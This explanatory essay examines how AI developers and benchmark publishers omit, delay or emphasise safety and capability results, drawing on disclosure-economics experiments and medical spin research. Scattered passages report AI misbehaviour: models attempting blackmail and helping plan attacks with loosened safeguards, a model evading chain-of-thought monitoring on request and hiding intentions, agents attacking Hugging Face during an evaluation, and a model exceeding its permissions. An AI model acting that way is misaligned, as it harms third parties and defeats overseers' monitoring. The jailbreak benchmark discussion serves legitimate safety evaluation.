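Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, demonstrated the difference with four models from 2024. The researchers, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

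| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge scores, so a reader who saw only those scores would think the models were equally risky, even though GPT-4o complied far more often. Compliance rates alone would also mislead, because o1's rate was similar to Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would have a much more knowledgeable assistant. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

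At the time, few companies reported safety results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but it did not report how well the safeguards worked on the released models. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" to malicious users from Llama 3.1, but gave little evidence for this. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

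Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7 is over 200 pages long, and Anthropic states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. But Abraham and Bucknall point out that for some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reports the highest score from several internal versions, including some with the safeguards removed.

Reporting the highest of several scores (best-of-N selection) makes a model look worse on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it is a sensible way to estimate what a determined attacker might achieve. Readers still need to know which scores are maximums, because those scores don't describe the model that customers use.

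### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is one of the few cases where the public knew safety tests had been run but couldn't see the results. Google announced that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins" but did not publish a model report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises. At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major release more powerful than the best existing models.

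On 2 April, a Google spokesperson told the two journalists that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it. The statement rules out a lack of testing, but it gives no reason to think the results were bad. Google may simply have been slow. Either way, anyone who adopted the model in those first weeks could read about its capabilities but not its safety tests.

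Companies other than Google also fell behind. OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool for writing long research summaries, weeks before publishing its report on it. Meta published a report on Llama 4, but critics found it short and lacking in detail.

Google eventually published material on Gemini 2.5, but it reported less about social impacts than it had for PaLM 2, a model from two years earlier (May 2023). Reuel and colleagues included the Gemini 2.5 material in their study, which scored seven social impact topics. They gave it the top score of 3 for privacy, 1 for bias and for sensitive content, and 0 for the other four topics. PaLM 2 had received a 3 on five of the seven.

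The leading companies have published safety reports more quickly for their latest models. 9to5Google reported the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and Davies and Bearman used Google's safety report on it in an audit that ends in mid-October. Anthropic's reports on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated 1 and 22 September, the days it released those models.

A report published promptly can still be hard to interpret. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Half as many could mean 10 flags instead of 20, or 1,000 instead of 2,000. Readers need the number of flags as well as the ratio to judge how often Astra misbehaves.

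### When developers publish bad results

Developers do sometimes publish results that make their own models look bad. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, and both published the findings on 27 August. As competitors, they had little reason to be lenient with each other. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, when tested with loosened safeguards, the models attempted blackmail and helped to plan terrorist attacks.

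OpenAI has also announced a worrying result before releasing a model. In August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) describes that level as the ability to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws. The announcement gave people who defend computer systems time to prepare. It was also partly an advertisement, since a model that can do this is very capable.

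OpenAI's findings about Astra's chain of thought are a better test of the company's candour, because publishing them had no such commercial benefit. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In its safety overview, OpenAI added that Astra could evade the company's monitoring when testers told it to, but was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The disclosure drew unwelcome attention, including from US senator Chris Van Hollen.

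Other companies have made similar admissions. According to Davies and Bearman, Google wrote that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was "more challenging" to monitor than that of past models, though still legible. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had become slightly better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, which could help a model hide its intentions. xAI corrected an error in its earlier safety reporting in its report on Grok 4.1.

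These examples show that developers publish some bad results, but not how many others they withhold. A company that discloses one weakness may still withhold a worse one. The chain-of-thought findings also come mostly from developers' private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat. That limits how well anyone can judge the size of a problem, even when the developer admits to it.

### Models that fail and never come out

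Developers normally publish a model report when they release a model, so there may be no report on a model that fails its safety tests and stays inside the company. For example, a developer might test six models over two years and find that they give harmful replies to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 9% and 14% of prompts. If it releases only the four that fail less than 5% of the time, the published failure rates average 2.5%, while the average for all six models is 5.5%.

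This developer treated its customers well by keeping the two worst models from them, and every figure it published is correct. But a regulator who used its four reports to judge how reliably it can build a safe model would be too optimistic.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety when the developer's other models have failed the same kind of test. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails on at most 10 of 200 test prompts, or 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 8% has about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the developer builds ten such models and tests each on its own random set of prompts, there is about a 51% chance that at least one will pass. Readers who see only the passing model's report would reasonably trust it, but they would want the model tested again if they knew that the other nine had failed.

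An unreleased model can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Fortune reports that one of the models with a key role was unreleased, and that OpenAI has not publicly named it and has since deactivated it. OpenAI and METR have both published accounts, so the public knows a fair amount about what the agents did. But without the model's name, nobody outside the company can look for its earlier safety results or check them for warning signs.

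In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes did things it had no permission to do. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the results of those tests. The short description in the press doesn't show how often this happened, how serious the cases were, or whether the model did worse than the version already on sale.

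That last comparison would be especially useful because OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra lists staying within its authorized scope as one of the model's improvements. If OpenAI publishes scores only for the model that improved, readers will have detailed evidence of the company's success on this problem and almost none of its later failure.

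## When is there a good reason to leave a result out?

A publisher can have a good reason to leave out a result when the test is faulty or the details would help an attacker. But a publisher can use the same reasons as excuses to hide a bad score. To tell the difference, readers need to know when the publisher adopted the reason and whether it would have left out a good score on the same grounds.

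### When the benchmark is faulty

Dropping a faulty benchmark is often the honest thing to do. If a test rejects correct answers, or if developers have trained their models on the answers, the score is misleading. Publishing the score with a warning stops helping once someone copies the score without the warning.

OpenAI gave this reason twice in 2026, for SWE-bench Verified and then for SWE-bench Pro. Both are skill benchmarks. A model gets a real program's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it passes the task if its changes pass tests it hasn't seen. OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and selected 500. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro, made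 by the data company Scale AI, instead, but retracted that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks judged faulty | 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to the engineers |
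| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Corrected scores published with the audit | None | None |

On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found two faults that push scores in opposite directions. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, so correct fixes failed. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, and the best score was already 80.9%. But models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of certain tasks or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would be worth 6.2 percentage points. No simple adjustment would therefore correct the old scores.

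OpenAI's audit was also better at finding faults that lower scores than faults that raise them, because it covered only tasks that a model often failed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original programs reviewed fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers may reject code for reasons the tests were never meant to cover, such as style, but passing the tests clearly doesn't show that a fix is good enough to merge.

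Faulty tasks can also raise scores, as the SWE-bench Pro results show. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are faulty, only 531 are sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. If the engineers' count of 249 is right, it must have passed at least 105. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered a detail that the task left out.

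OpenAI ran both audits itself and sells coding models that compete on these benchmarks, but several outsiders have reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified, once judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low but now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. In *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person who audited all of SWE-bench Pro reported that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This person had told the maintainers and got no reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI's retraction.

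Nobody seems to have corrected the scores that developers had already published. OpenAI advised them to "carefully examine results" on SWE-bench Pro but gave no new figures. In February 2026, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI retested important models on SWE-bench Verified, but it did so because it had upgraded its own software. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* gives task-by-task results for 134 systems, so outsiders could make some of the corrections if they knew which tasks were faulty. OpenAI's announcement describes a few faulty tasks as examples but doesn't list all 82.

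These withdrawals don't show that any developer has hidden a bad safety score, but skill scores can also affect safety decisions. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI wrote that a model's ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key part of a risk level in its safety policy. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

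OpenAI probably acted in good faith, because it gave up its own good scores along with everyone else's and published an embarrassing retraction. The same reason for leaving out a result would be much less convincing from a developer that discovered faults in a benchmark just after its new model did badly, kept quoting the old model's score, and didn't say what the faults were.

### When every model passes

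Developers also drop benchmarks that have become too easy. If every leading model scores between 97% and 99% on a mathematics test, a buyer learns almost nothing from the differences, and a harder test is a better use of the space in the report.

Near-perfect scores are a weaker reason to drop a safety benchmark than to drop other benchmarks. A model that replies safely 99% of the time fails ten times as often as one that replies safely 99.9% of the time, which matters if millions of people use it. A new model can also fail a test that its predecessors passed, and nobody will find out if the developer has stopped running it. A sensible compromise is to keep running the old test and report its score in a single line.

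It can also be hard to tell whether a benchmark has become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab lists SWE-bench Verified as not saturated, and the top score is 80.9%. But if the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the best model could fairly have gained less than 3 more points.

### When details would help an attacker

The argument for secrecy is strongest when a benchmark measures how easily people can get dangerous help from a model. An attacker can copy a published jailbreak and use it at once. If anyone can download the model, its developer can't fix the copies people already have. Developers could also train a model to refuse the published prompts without making it safer in general.

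For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) had to decide how much to publish about eight downloadable models. They sent each model 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and hate, and then sent the same prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers chose prompts that most models handled safely but at least two had failed, so these rates don't show how often the models give unsafe replies in everyday use.

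The average hides a large difference between models. For the three smaller ones, the share of unsafe replies rose by about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been close to zero:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5 points

So the average rise of 7.57 points describes neither group well, and someone who relied on it alone when planning to run a small model on a laptop would badly underestimate the risk. Maple and colleagues report the 21-point figure in their summary, directly after the average, and call it preliminary. That caution is justified because one of the three smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the models the researchers had used to choose the most effective jailbreaks, which may have made it look worse. The results for the larger models are uncertain too. Three of them gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks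 than to the plain prompts, possibly because they failed to understand the rewritten versions or because the automated judge misread their replies.

MLCommons names all eight models, but it doesn't say which one is most likely to help with a particular kind of harm.

| Material | What MLCommons published |
|---|---|
| Names of the models | All eight |
| Overall grade and rise in unsafe replies | For each model |
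| Results by category of harm | Only for all eight models together |
| Results by category of attack | Only for all eight models together |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | Yes |
| Attack prompts and code | No, but authorised reviewers may inspect them |
| The judge's models, prompts and thresholds | No, but authorised reviewers may inspect them |

MLCommons decided what to release by considering the worst realistic harm from each item rather than the typical harm, because it could not take back a published result. For weapons that can kill large numbers of people, it expects never to publish results for individual models. The public still learns that unsafe replies in this category rose from 3.65% to 17.85% across the eight models, which is enough to show a serious problem without telling an attacker which model to download. However, a company choosing among the eight can't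 find out which one to avoid because of this problem.

"Authorised reviewers" means auditors and trusted researchers who work under controlled conditions. So far, according to MLCommons, a member organisation has reviewed the attacks. This gives some protection against mistakes, but an outside review would be more convincing because the consortium's members include AI developers. One of the report's contributors is affiliated with Google DeepMind, and Google makes two of the eight models.

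Before publishing, MLCommons gave the developers 14 days' notice and sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and outside experts. Child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed the plan for results on child sexual exploitation. They argued for more openness because results for individual models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish those results in future editions.

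Developers could decline publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight did so. But MLCommons had limited the benchmark to downloadable models, partly because the terms of commercial services may forbid such attacks. The best-known versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are therefore missing, and readers can't assume the results apply to them.

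### When the sample is too small

MLCommons withholds most results for individual models mainly because it can't yet calculate their margins of error properly, rather than because it fears misuse. It says it would publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, a condition that a member organisation had suggested.

The small sample sizes support this decision. Each model received only 24 plain prompts per category, so a single reply changes its rate by more than 4 percentage points. A model that gave two unsafe replies out of 24 would have a measured rate of 8.3%, but its true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 27%. Even the combined figures rest on few unsafe replies. The 1.56% rate for plain prompts about violent crime, for example, comes from 3 unsafe replies out of 192.

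More prompts would not solve the whole problem, because the automated judge also makes mistakes. Maple and colleagues compared it with human reviewers and found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge with them would flag at least 37.9% of all replies, and this one flagged 18.65%. The replies that people checked were probably harder to judge than most. Readers therefore can't use these error rates to correct the published results, and the overall figures also warrant some caution.

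A small sample is a poor reason to leave out a result when the publisher could have tested more, or when it chose the minimum sample size after seeing the score. Arena avoided the second problem by setting its minimum of 1,000 votes in advance. A developer is being selective if it publishes a 90% success rate from 50 questions but withholds a 40% failure rate from another 50 because the sample is too small.

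### When the model is experimental

Developers have a reasonable argument for keeping prototype results private. Nobody outside the company can use a prototype, its score may be out of date within a week, and a developer that had to publish every early result might stop asking outsiders to test its models. The same argument supports LMArena's private scores for unreleased models.

This reason should stop applying once the model is released. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google published its safety report, so calling a model like that experimental would not justify the delay. Under the policy in *ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, must publish results from pre-release tests within 30 days of the model's release. AI companies help fund the foundation, but it says it doesn't withhold or delay results at a sponsor's request.

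### When the tested company objects

A company may know its product much better than the tester does, and when it receives a bad score, it sometimes finds a real mistake in the test, such as the wrong software settings. A wrong score can unfairly damage a product, and a later correction may reach few of the people who saw the original. Testers should therefore listen to objections before they publish.

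Companies have far more reason to report mistakes that hurt them than mistakes that help them. Suppose ten models all deserve a score of 80, but random errors give five of them 76 and the other five 84. If the companies with low scores complain and the tester corrects only those scores, the average rises from 80 to 82. Each correction is accurate, but the ten models now look better as a group than they are. A tester that finds a fault in one score should check for it in all of them, including the high ones.

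MLCommons lets companies question their grades on AILuminate, its main safety benchmark, and admits that its automated judge can make mistakes. According to *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a company can't see which official prompts its model failed, because releasing them would let developers train on the test. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy makes it hard for the company to find specific mistakes. Companies can see individual replies in a practice test, and MLCommons says its policy aims to give them this test and notice before it includes their systems.

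Allowing companies to withdraw is riskier, since they may already know from a practice test roughly how well they will do. One AILuminate results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, gives grades for three systems and lists another three as left out. The omitted systems were versions of xAI's Grok, Tencent's Hunyuan and NVIDIA's Nemotron, whose makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit their results. The three published grades were all Good or Very Good. The missing systems did not necessarily do badly, since a company may object to a test for other reasons. But because MLCommons named them, readers know that the published grades may not be typical.

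### When praise might work better than blame

The ADL led with Claude to show other companies what is possible. Praise may also keep companies willing to cooperate, while public shaming may make them defensive. That is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence of how companies respond to each approach.

Even if this reason is true, it justifies only the order of the results, as in the ADL's case. Unlike the other reasons, it can only remove bad scores.

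### Three checks

Readers can't see a publisher's motives, but they can often check how it made the decision. The cases above suggest three questions:

- Did the publisher fix the rule before it knew the score?
- Did it apply the rule equally to good scores?
- Did it announce the omission and let an independent reader inspect what it left out?

| Decision | Rule fixed first? | Applied equally to good scores? | Announced and open to inspection? |
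|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified | No, it began the audit after progress had slowed | Mostly: it dropped every score, but audited only tasks that a model often failed | Announced, and the tasks are public, but without a full list of faulty ones |
| OpenAI withdraws its support for SWE-bench Pro | No | Yes, and the audit also looked for tests that were too lenient | Announced, with counts and a description of the method |
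| MLCommons withholds results by category for each model | Unclear, since it consulted people who had seen preliminary results | Yes, for all eight models | Announced, and open to authorised reviewers |
| MLCommons leaves out AILuminate systems at their makers' request | Unclear, since a company may know its practice score | Not necessarily, since each company can decide for itself | Names announced, but no results |
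| ARC Prize Foundation omits a test setting | Partly: its policy requires an explanation but leaves room for judgement | The policy makes no exception for good scores | It promises to announce and explain each omission |
| The ADL leaves Grok's score out of its press release | No known rule | No, it gave the best score | Not announced in the release, but the full report contains the score |

A publisher can fail the first check for an innocent reason. OpenAI could not have written a rule about the faults in SWE-bench Verified before it knew about them, and scores that have stopped rising are a sensible reason to look for faults. The second check matters more in such cases. If OpenAI had dropped only the tasks its own models failed, its scores would have risen, and readers would have had good reason to distrust the audit.

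The third check can also be met to different degrees. Anyone can read the ADL's full report, whereas MLCommons decides who may inspect its jailbreaks. An independent panel of three academics reviews the ARC Prize Foundation's policy, but not every individual result. Publishing every jailbreak would be dangerous, so an outside auditor with access to everything is probably the best that readers can hope for there.

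A rule can pass all three checks and still miss important results. The ARC Prize Foundation's 30-day deadline for an unreleased model runs from the day the model comes out. If a developer dislikes the test results and never releases the model, the deadline never arrives. Counting from the end of the test would close that gap, but developers might then be less willing to let outsiders test their models early.

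## Do readers notice what a report leaves out?

Readers tend to assume that a missing result is better than it is. In laboratory experiments, people become somewhat suspicious when someone withholds a number, but they still guess too high, so hiding a bad result usually benefits the person hiding it. Most of the evidence comes from economics and medicine. The experiments on AI users described below tested warnings about chatbots, not published scores.

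### Why silence should count as bad news

In theory, developers would publish even weak results without being forced to. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers who can easily prove the quality of their products will do so, even if it is mediocre, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) illustrate the argument with films in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, and it also applies to safety scores. Suppose many developers run the same safety test, on which every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Each developer knows its own score and can publish or withhold it, but can't lie about it. Each wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

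Suppose every developer with a score below 50 publishes nothing. Readers who work this out will estimate a silent developer's score at 25, the average of the scores from 0 to 50. A developer that scored 40 then does better to publish, and so does every other developer above 25. The unpublished scores now run only from 0 to 25, so readers lower their estimate to 12.5, and every developer above 12.5 publishes. The cutoff keeps halving, in a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

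Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers assume that a developer that publishes nothing scored the average, 50. Every developer below 50 then looks better by staying silent. These developers actually average 25, so readers overrate them by 25 points on average. A developer that scored 45 gains 5 points from silence and one that scored 10 gains 40, so developers with the least safe models benefit most.

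Real audiences probably contain both kinds of reader. Let s be the share of readers who assume 50, and suppose the rest correctly work out the average of the silent scores. If developers care about the average estimate across all readers, they will publish any score above this cutoff:

cutoff = 100 × s ÷ (1 + s)

| Share of readers who assume 50 | Scores developers withhold | True average of those scores | Readers' average estimate |
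|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Below 16.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| 50% | Below 33.3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 100% | Below 50 | 25 | 50 |

A few naive readers are therefore enough to keep the worst scores unpublished. Even careful readers, who correctly estimate the average score of the developers that don't publish, can't tell one that scored 2 from one that scored 15.

The theory also assumes that readers know the developer has a result to publish. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that unravelling can fail when readers are unsure of this, or when publishing is expensive. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an AI developer never ran a test or ran it and withheld the result. Suppose half of the developers never ran the test, and their models are as safe on average as everyone else's. Even a perfectly logical reader should then estimate a silent developer's score at about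 41. Any developer that ran the test and scored below 41 would therefore look safer by withholding its result.

### Guessing a hidden number

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the theory in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a set of experiments at Harvard Business School with 324 people, most of them undergraduates. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the participants at random and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number truthfully or send a blank message. The other member, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed higher numbers. Everyone knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that a blank message meant the sender had chosen not to report.

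Contrary to what the theory predicts, senders did not report every number above 1, and receivers did not always guess 1 when they saw a blank.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
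| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess for a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers did treat a blank as bad news. Someone who ignored the sender's motives would have guessed 3, the average of the five numbers. In the groups without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25, which was about 60% of the way from 3 to the right answer. A sender with a 2 was therefore still better off saying nothing.

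Receivers underestimated how often senders reported middling numbers. In the group with fixed roles, participants thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, but 42% had. They therefore believed that unreported numbers were 2s or 3s more often than they really were. Swapping roles made little difference, even though it let people hide bad numbers themselves before guessing what others had hidden.

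Higher pay didn't help much either. When Jin and colleagues offered some participants ten times the usual payment for one more decision, receivers' guesses were about as costly as before, relative to the best available guess.

Feedback made guesses more accurate. When the researchers revealed the secret number after every round, the average guess in the last 15 rounds fell to 1.50, almost exactly the true average of 1.46. In the group with fixed roles and no feedback, receivers' average guess in those rounds was still 2.18, when the true average was 1.59.

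Telling participants how senders behaved in general helped much less. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed participants how often senders in their session had reported each number. In the group without feedback, the average guess for a blank was 2.13 before they saw these figures and 2.17 afterwards. So people who learn that AI companies often withhold bad results may still not think less of a particular company that has reported nothing.

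Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work better for a cereal's crunchiness, which buyers notice at once, than for the cleanliness of a restaurant kitchen. A chatbot's safety is more like the kitchen's cleanliness, because most users never see a failure and so get no feedback to correct an overestimate.

Secret numbers are very different from safety reports, and students playing for about $27 may reason differently from a hospital's purchasing team. But omissions were easier to notice in the experiment than they are in real life. Receivers saw a blank and knew the sender had withheld the number. A 200-page model report has no blanks for missing benchmarks, so readers have to know that a benchmark exists before they can wonder about its score.

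### One score shown and another missing

Developers usually publish some scores and leave out others, which might make an omission easier to notice. If a company publishes its model's score for refusing weapons requests but not its score for bias, readers could ask why. Farina and Leccese tested this idea with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played a game much like the one at Harvard, without feedback. The other half played a version with two secret numbers, in which the sender could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately.

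Senders expected the second number to make receivers more suspicious, and they reported more bad news, disclosing 33.4% of the 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% in the game with one number. But receivers didn't become more suspicious. In both games, their guesses for a missing number stayed close to 3, as if the sender had hidden it at random.

Given how often senders reported each number, unreported numbers would have averaged about 1.8 in the game with one number and 1.9 in the game with two. Receivers therefore guessed more than a full point too high on a five-point scale, about twice the overestimate in the Harvard groups without feedback. Part of the difference could come from the rules, since receivers at Maryland had to guess whole numbers.

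The senders' behaviour is more encouraging. They published more bad results because they feared that withholding them would arouse suspicion, though it didn't. Developers might do the same if they expect journalists and regulators to notice missing results, at least until they learn that few people do.

Favourable information from another source can make senders less likely to disclose their own. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public clue about the sender's number. When the clue was favourable, receivers guessed higher if the sender left the number blank, and senders disclosed less. In some cases, receivers ended up knowing less than they would have without the clue. The loss was greatest when the clue was moderately reliable, because it was accurate enough to change receivers' guesses but too imprecise to replace the missing number.

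A company's general reputation could work like this clue. If people believe a developer is careful, they may assume its missing safety scores are good, which would give the developer less reason to publish them. Chen and Jin didn't test AI companies, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

### Films without reviews and degrees without grades

Film releases offer a good test, outside the laboratory, of whether buyers infer that a product is worse when the seller withholds information about it. Studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes withhold one they expect critics to dislike. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American cinemas between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. When critics later reviewed these films, they rated them about 32 points lower on average than the others, on a scale from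 0 to 100.

Films that studios withheld from critics took between 6% and 35% more on their opening weekend than reviewed films, depending on the period, after accounting for critics' ratings, budgets, advertising, genre and other factors. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, withheld films would have earned about as much as reviewed films of the same quality. For a typical withheld film, which earned $25 million, the advantage would be worth between $1.5 million and $8.75 million. It was larger and statistically clearer in 2006–2009, when studios withheld 18% of films, than in 2000–2005, when they withheld 6%.

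Audiences also seem to have regretted buying some of these tickets. Fans rated withheld films lower than the critics' scores would predict, which fits the idea that they had expected too much. *To Review or Not to Review?*, a companion paper by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), reports the same disappointment and estimates the extra revenue from withholding at 10–30%.

Brown and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that withholding a film from critics causes the extra revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold and presumably pick those with the most to gain. A film that critics would have loved would probably earn less without reviews.

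Lane and Zhou (2022) avoided this problem in *Failure of unravelling theory?* by deciding for themselves what to hide. They sent employers 12,301 job applications and varied whether each one gave the applicant's degree classification, a grade for the whole degree. Applicants who left it out got significantly more positive replies than those who reported the lowest class, and employers treated them much like applicants with a middling grade.

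This is close to the assumption of 50 in the worked example, and it came from people who read applications as part of their job. Lane and Zhou also found evidence against the explanation that recruitment software had skipped the missing grade. A company that buys AI models might be equally forgiving of a developer that leaves out a safety score, although a large buyer can ask for the score before signing.

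Some evidence suggests that people do take missing information into account. Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon (2024) ran a game in which one player decided whether to cooperate with a stranger who might take advantage. Cooperation was as high when strangers could choose whether to disclose their past behaviour as when they had to disclose it. People may judge silence more harshly when they stand to lose from trusting the wrong person. Someone choosing a chatbot rarely feels that kind of risk, because the harm from an unsafe reply is uncertain and often falls on somebody else.

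### When a report contains everything but stresses the good news

Selective emphasis is a different problem, because anyone who looks can find the weak result. Medical researchers have studied it as "spin", which is writing that makes a result look better than it is.

*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 reports on the subject, found only two that examined the effect on readers. In one, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues randomly assigned cancer researchers to read summaries of clinical trials with or without spin. Those who read the slanted summaries rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on average. The 95% range runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero.

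The same readers rated the slanted trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, and were more interested in reading the full article, by 0.77 points. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong with the study, but still came away with a better opinion of the treatment. Their interest in the full article is mildly reassuring for groups like the ADL that print weak results only in the full report. But interested readers may not open the report, and cancer researchers read scientific papers far more often than parents choosing a chatbot do.

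Spin in a scientific summary usually reaches the public. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 medical trials from the summary through the press release to the news. Of the 17 trials with spin in the summary, 16 had the same spin in both the press release and the news. Of the 24 without spin in the summary, only three had spin in the press release, and journalists repeated it each time. People who assessed the treatments from the news alone overestimated the benefit for 10 of the 41 trials.

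Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) looked at a larger sample in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*. They compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news, summarises their results:

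| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice that the original paper doesn't support | 40% | 36% |
| Claims that one thing causes another when the study found only a correlation | About 33% | 39% |

Exaggeration was about as common in the press releases as in the news, so much of it seems to have begun with the universities. Stories also tended to exaggerate when the matching press release did. That doesn't prove that journalists copied the exaggeration, because anyone writing about certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in a later paper, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, that the exaggerated press releases hadn't attracted more coverage. If the same is true of AI, a group that slants its press release may mislead readers without gaining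 extra publicity.

Some evidence suggests that criticism also improves press releases. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found that 28% of press releases about correlational studies overstated causation in 2014, compared with 13% in 2015, after wide publicity for Sumner and colleagues' first paper. The margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the fall, as could other changes. The drop in exaggerated news stories was not statistically significant, and press releases and news stories remained closely linked.

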